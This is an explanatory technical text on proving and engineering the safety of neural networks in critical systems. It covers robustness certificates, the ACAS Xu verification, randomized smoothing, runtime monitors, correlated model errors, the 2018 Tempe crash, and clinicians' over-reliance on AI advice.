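A deployer can also compute a certificate for each image as it arrives. If an attacker has altered that image by no more than $\varepsilon$, the original lies within the certified distance, so the network would have given it the same answer. The certificate doesn't show whether that answer is right.

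The limit can apply to each pixel or to the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on the total can allow less change than it seems to. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If black is 0 and white is 1, a total change of 1 lets an attacker move every number by $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255. The ImageNet attacks on the RobustBench leaderboard can move every number by four levels, a total change of about 6.

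### Checking an aircraft's collision advice

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on aircraft hardware. Engineers then built 45 small networks that imitate the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and both speeds) and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

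Earlier testing used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't cover every combination of five continuous numbers. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the networks instead.

Each network has 300 hidden units. A unit computes a weighted sum and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we knew which units had positive sums, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm could determine whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units allow $2^{300}$ combinations of positive and negative sums, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

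Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of positive and negative cases. It starts from a trial solution in which some units break the ReLU rule, then repairs these units one at a time. It splits the problem into a positive and a negative case for a unit only after that unit has needed five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

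| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved | 11 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
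| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | Not given |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

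Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 checks on these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

### Bound propagation by hand

The best current verifiers rely on bound propagation, which calculates how far each unit's value can move when the input changes. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

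$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2-3.5$$

Suppose a positive $y$ means "healthy". For the input (6, 4), the hidden units are 10 and 2, so $y$ is 4.5. An attacker can change each input by up to 2, so $x_1$ can range from 4 to 8 and $x_2$ from 2 to 6. Can the attacker make $y$ negative?

The quickest method calculates a separate range for each unit. The sum $x_1+x_2$ is at least 6, so $h_1$ is at least 6. The difference $x_1-x_2$ is between −2 and 6, so $h_2$ is at most 6. The lower bound on $y$ is therefore 6 − 6 − 3.5 = −3.5, and the proof fails.

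But the attacker can't do this, because the first unit falls to 6 only if $x_1$ is 4, and the second rises to 6 only if $x_1$ is 8. The property is true, but the bounds are too loose to prove it because they don't account for both units depending on the same inputs.

A tighter method keeps the inputs in the formula and replaces the bent ReLU function with a straight line that lies on or above it:

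$$h_2 \le 0.75\,(x_1-x_2)+1.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y \ge 0.25\,x_1+1.75\,x_2-5 \ge -0.5.$$

This is much closer but still not a proof, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1-x_2$ and $y = 2x_2-3.5$, which is at least 0.5. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1+x_2-3.5$, which is at least 2.5. The output is positive in both cases, so no allowed change can alter the answer.

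One split was enough here, but 40 uncertain units could require about a trillion cases. In a deep network, loose bounds in one layer also loosen those in the next. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so any verifier is probably extremely slow on some networks. If a verifier runs out of time, the deployer learns nothing about whether the property is true.

Developers can make proofs easier by training the network to keep its bounds tight, or by building it so that its output can't change quickly as the input changes. In the second case, if the top score leads by a margin $m$, and that margin can change by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the input, then no input change smaller than $m/K$ can alter the answer. Computing this certificate takes almost no extra work, but limiting how quickly the output can change tends to make the network less accurate.

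### Randomized smoothing

Another method works with any classifier, because it never examines the network's internal calculations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed a system that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get the majority answer, no total change smaller than

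$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter that answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

The formula works because altering the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, a shift of size $r$ lowers the share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$.

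Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so $p$ has to be estimated from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. By the same formula as for failure-free testing, about 690 copies that all get the same answer are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99. For the same bound, about 2,070 unanimous copies reduce the chance of a false certificate to one in a billion. Certifying larger changes is harder, since even 10,000 unanimous copies would raise the radius only to about 1.6 at 99.9% confidence.

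The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so the deployed system has to use the vote. For a car camera that takes ten pictures a second, 690 copies of each would mean running the network 6,900 times a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification, using a linear approximation of the network around each image. A deployer should ask how the method accounts for the error in that approximation, because a proof about the approximation does not automatically apply to the network.

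Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because noise hides detail. The same paper compares earlier versions of smoothing that use other kinds of noise and measure a change by summing its absolute size across all pixels. When this sum was limited to 0.5, networks with ordinary training had certified accuracies of 10% to 13% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Training on noisy images raised this to between 56% and 70%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes another remedy, in which an image-generating model removes the noise from each copy before the classifier receives it.

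More noise does not always give a larger radius. If raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered $p$ from 0.99 to 0.70, the radius would fall from 1.16 to 0.52.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 checks, or 94%. That percentage depends on which problems people submitted, and nearly a third of the checks involved very small text classifiers. Results for individual tasks are more informative:

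| Task | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Stability of a simulated drone | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Photographs, with small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs, with networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
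| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The tool settled nearly all the control problems but did worse on images. The traffic-sign checks used only nine images, each tested with five limits on how much the image could change. The traffic-sign networks are unusual because most of their parameters can take only two values, but two of them correctly classified over 95% of ordinary German signs. The vision transformers, which their designers had shrunk to make proofs feasible, had fewer than 80,000 parameters, far fewer than general-purpose models have.

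Developers can certify networks with billions of parameters if they design them for it. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) limited how quickly each layer's output could change with its input and trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters. The table compares their best results with those of the networks trained for certification in the competition.

| Images and limit | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
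|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 brightness levels per pixel | Competition | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per pixel | Competition | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.14 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, total change of 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, total change of 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the limit of 8 levels, the best network on RobustBench kept 75.3% accuracy under attack, more than twice the highest proven accuracy of 35.5%. The gap is how much accuracy a deployer currently gives up to get a proof. Because the two figures come from different networks, the gap can't be used to estimate how many attacks the testers missed.

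A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. A false claim of proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, for example, the tool that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 checks, compared with the winner's 123. Nobody refuted any of them, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples and warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, and anyone deploying a model in a high-stakes setting has good reason to ask for such proofs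 now.

### Stickers and other patches

A sticker can change a few pixels completely, so a certificate for small changes to every pixel doesn't cover it. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) study certificates against an attacker who can replace everything inside one square of limited size, anywhere in the image.

The basic method makes several copies of the image and blanks out a different region in each, choosing the regions so that at least one of them would completely cover any possible patch. Suppose the network classifies every blanked copy of a clean stop-sign image as a stop sign. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one blanked copy hides it and is identical to the corresponding copy of the clean image, so the network still classifies that copy as a stop sign. If the network classifies the full patched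 image as anything else, the system detects the mismatch and gives a warning.

This method can't certify an image if blanking out a region changes the network's answer. Zhou and colleagues extended it by also using the network's confidence. Their system can certify such an image if the network has low confidence in the wrong answers, and it gives a warning whenever the network has low confidence on a blanked-out copy. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, about 32 by 32 pixels, this cut the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1.

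The certificate guarantees a warning, not a correct answer. The system can also warn about clean images, and every warning needs a safe response. The guarantee does not cover a larger patch or several separate ones, such as a set of stickers spread across a stop sign.

### Ten copies with nearly the same accuracy

Copies of a network that are equally accurate on ordinary tests can differ in how many of their answers can be certified. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a small network to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. They stopped training each copy at 99.4% accuracy, then tried to certify its answers on 100 test images.

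The copies' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. At one limit on the size of the change, the share of images certified as robust averaged 54.3% across the copies, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. If every copy were equally robust, chance differences on 100 images would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points.

The average certified share fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as Le and Cao raised the limit by only a third. Within that range, a small difference in robustness between copies changes whether many images pass. Results varied less for networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars. At five of the six limits tested, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not far above what chance could produce, though it reached 11.8 points at the largest limit.

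Le and Cao argue that many published gains in certified accuracy are smaller than this variation and may be due to luck. Their experiment is weak evidence for that because it used ordinary training, whereas most of those gains came from methods designed to make networks more robust. It is good evidence that deployers should certify the exact copy they will use and certify it again after any retraining.

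Choosing the copy with the most certificates may not help much. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, copies that did well on one half of the digits also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97, but for the Mars pictures the correlation was as low as 0.31.

### Why a proof doesn't make a pedestrian detector safe

A network that answers "pedestrian" to every image would pass every robustness check, because its output never changes. A robustness certificate therefore doesn't show that an output is correct, though measuring the network's certified accuracy on labelled images would reveal its errors.

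A carmaker wants the network to answer "pedestrian" for every image that contains one. Nobody can define a pedestrian or pneumonia in terms of pixels, so researchers instead prove that the answer stays the same for images close to particular labelled ones. The changes these proofs cover are tiny compared with ordinary variation. When a person in a dark coat takes half a step in front of a white wall, pixels along the edge of the coat change from nearly black to nearly white, far more than the 8 levels in the certificates above. A certificate for one video frame therefore usually won't cover the next.

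Certificates don't detect dataset bias either. A pneumonia network that relied on a hospital's metal token could still receive certificates, because changing each pixel by a few levels doesn't hide a bright token. Certificates also don't stop a clinic from submitting another patient's photograph.

Some researchers have tried to describe images indirectly, using a second network that generates them. One problem in the 2026 competition starts with a distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A generator turns these into a picture, another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate agrees with the original distance. The winning tool proved this for 8 of 21 small ranges of distances and surroundings and found counterexamples in 12. Using a generator lets engineers write the property in metres instead of pixels, but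 the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which excludes a pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night if the generator never learned to draw one.

### Uses where engineers can write the property down

The objection is much weaker for networks whose inputs and outputs are physical quantities. An engineer can state exactly what "another aircraft is directly ahead and close" means in metres and degrees, and which advice would be unacceptable. For a power grid, the written limits cover quantities including the load on each line and the voltage at each point. For a drone's controller, the property to prove is that the drone returns to stable flight from any starting state in a given range. In another competition problem, networks forecast an aircraft part's remaining life, and the checks include whether the forecast moves in the right direction as sensor readings change.

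Proofs can provide useful evidence in collision avoidance, vehicle and flight control, grid operation and equipment maintenance. They are much less useful for reading scans, recognising faces or detecting pedestrians, where they cover only small changes to known examples.

Even in control tasks, engineers can write the wrong property. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They found counterexamples in 35 networks, but later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The ACAS Xu engineers had an unusual advantage because the lookup table already specified what the networks should do.

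A proof about a controller also depends on a model of the machine it controls. In the competition, the drone model was a small neural network trained to imitate a drone's motion in two dimensions. The proof applies to this model, so engineers need separate evidence that a real drone behaves like it.

The controller's inputs must also be correct. A proof that a car always brakes when an obstacle is within 30 metres applies to the distance the controller receives. If an attacker hides the obstacle from the car's lidar, the controller may not receive a distance in that range, and the car can hit the obstacle without violating the proved property.

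## Designing the system so that model errors do not cause harm

Some errors will remain however carefully a deployer tests a network. The National Academies write that learned components "will never be perfect" and that system designers must plan for this. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on systems that use machine learning, gives the example of a driverless train. Its designers should assume that the obstacle detector will be wrong at a time and for a reason they cannot predict, and design the rest of the train accordingly.

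Sometimes acting cautiously is enough to prevent harm. If a car's camera can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that the car slow down, turn up its headlights and leave a wide margin around anything unfamiliar that might move. But this works only if the system can detect when the network's answer is unreliable.

### Letting the model decline to answer

Suppose a network reads 10,000 scans and gets 5% of them wrong, mostly when its confidence is low. The hospital uses abstention, sending the scans with the lowest confidence to a radiologist who spends five minutes on each. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the trade-off between the radiologist's time and the errors caught.

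| Scans referred | Errors among the scans the network answers | Error rate on those scans | Radiologist hours | Total errors if radiologists get 5% of referred scans wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5.0% | 0 | 500 |
| 500 | 350 | 3.7% | 42 | 375 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 2.8% | 83 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 130 | 1.6% | 167 | 230 |
| 4,000 | 50 | 0.8% | 333 | 250 |

The first 500 referrals remove 150 of the network's errors and take about 17 minutes of staff time per error removed. The last 2,000 remove only 80, at about two hours per error, and they increase the total number of errors because the radiologists get 100 of those scans wrong. Referral reduces errors only when people make fewer mistakes than the network on the referred cases.

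A developer can make the error rate on the cases a network answers look very low by having it refer more cases to staff. A deployer should therefore ask what share of cases the network refers, how well staff perform on those cases, and whether some groups of patients are referred more often and wait longer.

Abstention also fails when the network is confidently wrong. In the X-ray attack by Finlayson and colleagues, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%, so referring low-confidence cases would have caught almost none of them. A car at speed has nobody to refer a case to, so it needs a safe default, and stopping in a freeway lane may not be safe.

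### Answer sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the right one. A confidence score alone carries no such guarantee. The National Academies illustrate the method with three photographs of a fox squirrel. The sets are built to contain the right label 99% of the time, and all three include "fox squirrel".

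To build such sets, the developer takes $n$ labelled calibration cases that the network did not train on. Each case gets a score $s_i$, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a high score means a bad miss. The developer sorts the scores and finds $q$, the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For a new case $X$, the answer set $C(X)$ contains every answer whose score would be at most $q$. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall at any position among all $n+1$ scores. It is therefore among the $k$ smallest with a probability of at least $k/(n+1)$, which gives

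$$\Pr[\,Y \in C(X)\,] \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $Y$ is the right answer. This holds for any network, however poor, but a poor network produces longer sets.

With 99 calibration X-rays and $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. An X-ray that the network rates as 95% pneumonia gets one diagnosis. One rated as 50% pneumonia, 40% heart failure and 10% healthy gets two, and the hospital might refer that X-ray to a doctor.

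The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it doesn't apply separately to the X-rays whose sets contain only one diagnosis. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 X-rays have such sets. A 90% guarantee allows about 100 misses, and if all of them fell among those 600, the single diagnoses would be right only 83% of the time.

Averages can hide poor results for a subgroup in the same way. If the sets contain the correct answer for only 50% of a group that makes up 5% of patients, they can still reach 90% overall by containing it for 92.1% of everyone else. Developers can calibrate each known group separately, but this takes more data. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 calibration cases in every group, because with fewer the method has to include every possible answer.

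The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Images from a new scanner may not resemble them, and an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't. If an attacker altered an X-ray to make the model confident in a wrong diagnosis, the set of possible diagnoses would probably contain only that one.

Calibration needs fairly little data, so developers can update it as conditions change if they learn the right answers quickly. The National Academies note that a car can check its forecast of a pedestrian's path within seconds. A hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result.

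### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector can look for inputs that are too unlike the training data for the network's output to be reliable. It usually compares the network's internal representation of a new input with those of the training cases, and raises an alarm if the new one is too far from all of them.

To test a detector for unfamiliar inputs, engineers leave some kinds of object out of training, then measure how often it flags those objects and how often it wrongly flags familiar ones. They can summarise the results as an AUC, which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as stranger than a random familiar one. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) points out that simple methods often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

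Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so most alarms will be false, as with the liveness checks. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise about 509 alarms per 10,000 inputs, of which fewer than ten will be correct.

A deeper weakness is that the test only measures performance on kinds of novelty the engineers thought of. The National Academies say that nobody can check before deployment whether these represent the kinds the system will encounter. It can also be unclear what "unfamiliar" means. Valentin asks whether an input counts as unfamiliar if the network has seen each of its features before but never in that combination.

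Networks tend to represent only what their training task required. If a new kind of object differs from known ones in a feature that never varied in the training data, its internal representation may look ordinary. Shortcuts are hard to detect for a related reason. The National Academies describe a system that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. A detector might treat a dog in snow as a typical picture of a bear, because snow was common in the bear pictures. Attackers can also search for an input that produces a wrong answer while keeping its internal representation close to that of a normal case.

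Engineers can more easily check whether a system is inside its operating domain when the check doesn't require a neural network. For example, they can use satellite positioning to check whether a car is on an approved road. Detecting fog is harder because a camera-based detector makes its own errors. For training such a detector, the National Academies recommend "surrounding" the domain with examples of every way the system could leave it, and having a separate team collect the test cases.

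### A simple controller that can take over

Some runtime monitors check whether the network's actions are about to become dangerous, so they do not need to detect whether its outputs are unreliable. In the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a complex controller runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. As the machine approaches an unsafe condition, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

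Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a version for cars. A learned system drives, while a safety layer looks for obstacles in the lidar data using a geometric method that involves no learning. Engineers can prove that this method will detect any obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the settings. The rule leads to a speed limit, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With invented values of $k = 0.02$ and $b = 0.2$ metres, the method always detects an obstacle one metre tall within 40 metres, and one 60 centimetres tall within 20 metres. A car that needs one second to react and brakes as hard as in the earlier lidar example could go at about 60 km/h if it only had to avoid the taller obstacle, but at about 40 km/h if it had to avoid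 both.

The earlier version can only make a full stop, and it may do so for an obstacle in the next lane. The cooperative version reduces this problem by letting the two layers exchange information:

- If the safety layer rejects a planned movement, it tells the learned system where the obstacle is and asks for a new plan. The car uses the new plan if it passes the safety check, and otherwise brakes.
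- The learned system tells the safety layer where the lanes are. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane.

Safety engineers normally forbid a verified safety layer from relying on learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that the layer can use a learned output and still keep its guarantee against missed obstacles, provided the output comes from a function independent of obstacle detection. The layer must not use data that the learned obstacle detector also depends on, because a fault in that data could make both fail.

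They tested this in a simulator by making the learned system miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each combination:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the earlier safety layer | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
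| With lane information added | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With an obstacle in its lane, the car stopped safely but never finished the route, partly because each run ended once the car stopped. In a different simulator, where the planner could accept a new constraint, the car found a way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

Ten runs without a collision would still be consistent with a true collision rate of about one in four, so the case for safety rests on the proof. The proof assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car. It therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road or an attacker spoofing the lidar. Lane and obstacle detection are also assumed to fail independently, but in this test both were outputs of one learned model using the same sensors, so a single problem could plausibly affect both. Bansal and colleagues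 calculate that if both fail, the cooperative version is at least as likely to let the error through as the earlier one.

### A network with a table of its mistakes

Engineers can correct the errors of a network that gives collision-avoidance advice in advance, because the lookup table it imitates already contains the right answers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) train a network on the whole table, compare its answers with every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a much smaller table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

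They built one system for advice on turning and another for advice on climbing and descending:

| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Entries checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, whereas the full table needs at least 4 GiB. Both agree with the original table at every point checked. They would still do so with a less accurate network, but the table of mistakes would be larger.

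Between those points the guarantee is weaker, because the system rounds each measurement to the nearest point in the table. The original system blends the values of neighbouring entries, so the two systems could give different advice. Both the systems tested were also simplified. In the turning system, for example, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full turning system would have about 10,000 times as many entries.

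Engineers can use this method only where they can list every input with its correct answer, which nobody can do for photographs of pedestrians.

### Why a second network adds less than it seems

Where no complete list of answers exists, designers often add a second channel to catch the first one's mistakes. If each channel misses one hazard in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 100 million. Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures have a common cause that defeats both. With a miss rate of $p$ for each channel, the chance that both fail is

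$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2p^2.$$

If two channels each fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and just 1% of those failures are shared, the chance of both failing together is about one in a million, a hundred times higher than if they failed independently. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce joint failures a hundredfold if the channels were independent, but only about tenfold if 1% of failures were still shared. A third channel would hardly help if the same cause defeated it too.

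Networks trained on similar data are likely to share failures because their data has the same gaps, wrong labels and shortcuts. An attack that fools one network can also fool another, as happened with the X-rays.

Language models provide good evidence of shared errors because researchers can easily give many of them the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared a majority vote of 15 models with the best single model. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

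Voting, or any other way of choosing among models, can't succeed when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 leading models and found that, on open-ended questions, estimates based on how pairs of models err together understated how often every model was wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, the models were almost never all wrong, probably because at least one will usually pick the right option by luck. A deployer should therefore count the cases where all the models fail on the task they will perform in use.

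Buying models from different companies may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they have the same developer or basic architecture, or if they are more accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference in shared error between models of the same family and others. Two models' average errors on a question had a correlation of about 0.65, even after adjustments for extreme values. Wrong answer keys explained little of the correlation.

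*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how differently 38 models produce their outputs. Groups of models chosen to differ in this way agreed on the same wrong answer less often than equally capable groups. Using sensors that work on different physical principles loses much of its benefit if one piece of software has to interpret all their readings before the machine can act.

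### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe in 2018 had lidar, radar and cameras, a factory-fitted emergency braking system and a human supervisor. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | Where it expected her to go |
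|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres away, much farther than it needed to stop. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

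The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, as designed, held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the supervisor time to take over, but the car did not warn the supervisor when the delay began. When it ended, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash. The software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

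Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors, but the results suggest that Uber gave up a valuable independent layer of protection.

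The only remaining safeguard was the supervisor, whose phone was streaming a television show. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Uber had earlier reduced the number of supervisors in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the remaining supervisor.

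The NTSB found that the probable cause was the supervisor's failure to watch the road, and thought an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight, including its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The supervisor had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's design relied on her to notice and handle the emergencies that the software could not, without a timely warning. A person who looks away a third of the time will miss many hazards that last only a second or two, even if they react quickly.

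### How far people follow wrong advice

Doctors who review a network's answers usually have more time than a driver, but seeing an answer can influence their judgement. They may then repeat the network's error instead of catching it.

In the clearest experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

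| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect was large even among experts. But the system was simulated, so the experiment can't show how often doctors follow wrong advice from a real product they know well.

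Wrong advice did less harm in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the advice was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. The harm may have been smaller because the researchers recorded each participant's answer before showing any advice, which could make people less willing to change it, but the tasks also differed between the studies. If the advice were right 90% of the time, the average gain would be 11.6 points, which would hide the harm from wrong advice.

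People can also reject too much good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a quarter of the advice was wrong. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice but also 28% of the correct advice. They therefore responded appropriately in about 64% of trials, but would have done so in 75% if they had accepted all the advice. More detailed displays changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

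Warnings and explanations don't reliably stop people from following a model's errors either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

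Abstention may affect how people treat the answers a model does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), among experts whose first answers were wrong, acceptance of the system's advice rose from 60.6% to 67.2% for those who had seen it abstain and fell from 56.7% to 41.4% for those who had received advice every time. But the advice was always appropriate, so the experiment doesn't show whether abstention helps experts reject bad advice or only makes them trust the system more.

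The person using a system can also affect the model's input. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a test in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. Its advice didn't improve their biopsy decisions, which were right 69.8% of the time before and 69.2% after.

The same review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the model's answer and the final decision. A deployer can then count how often the advice turned a right decision into a wrong one and how often it helped. Recording the first decision before showing the model's answer also preserves an independent opinion. In a trial away from patient care, the deployer can include cases where the advice is known to be wrong and measure how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. If they catch 40%,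 human review leaves 60% of the network's errors uncorrected, and the estimate of the whole system's failure rate should use that figure.

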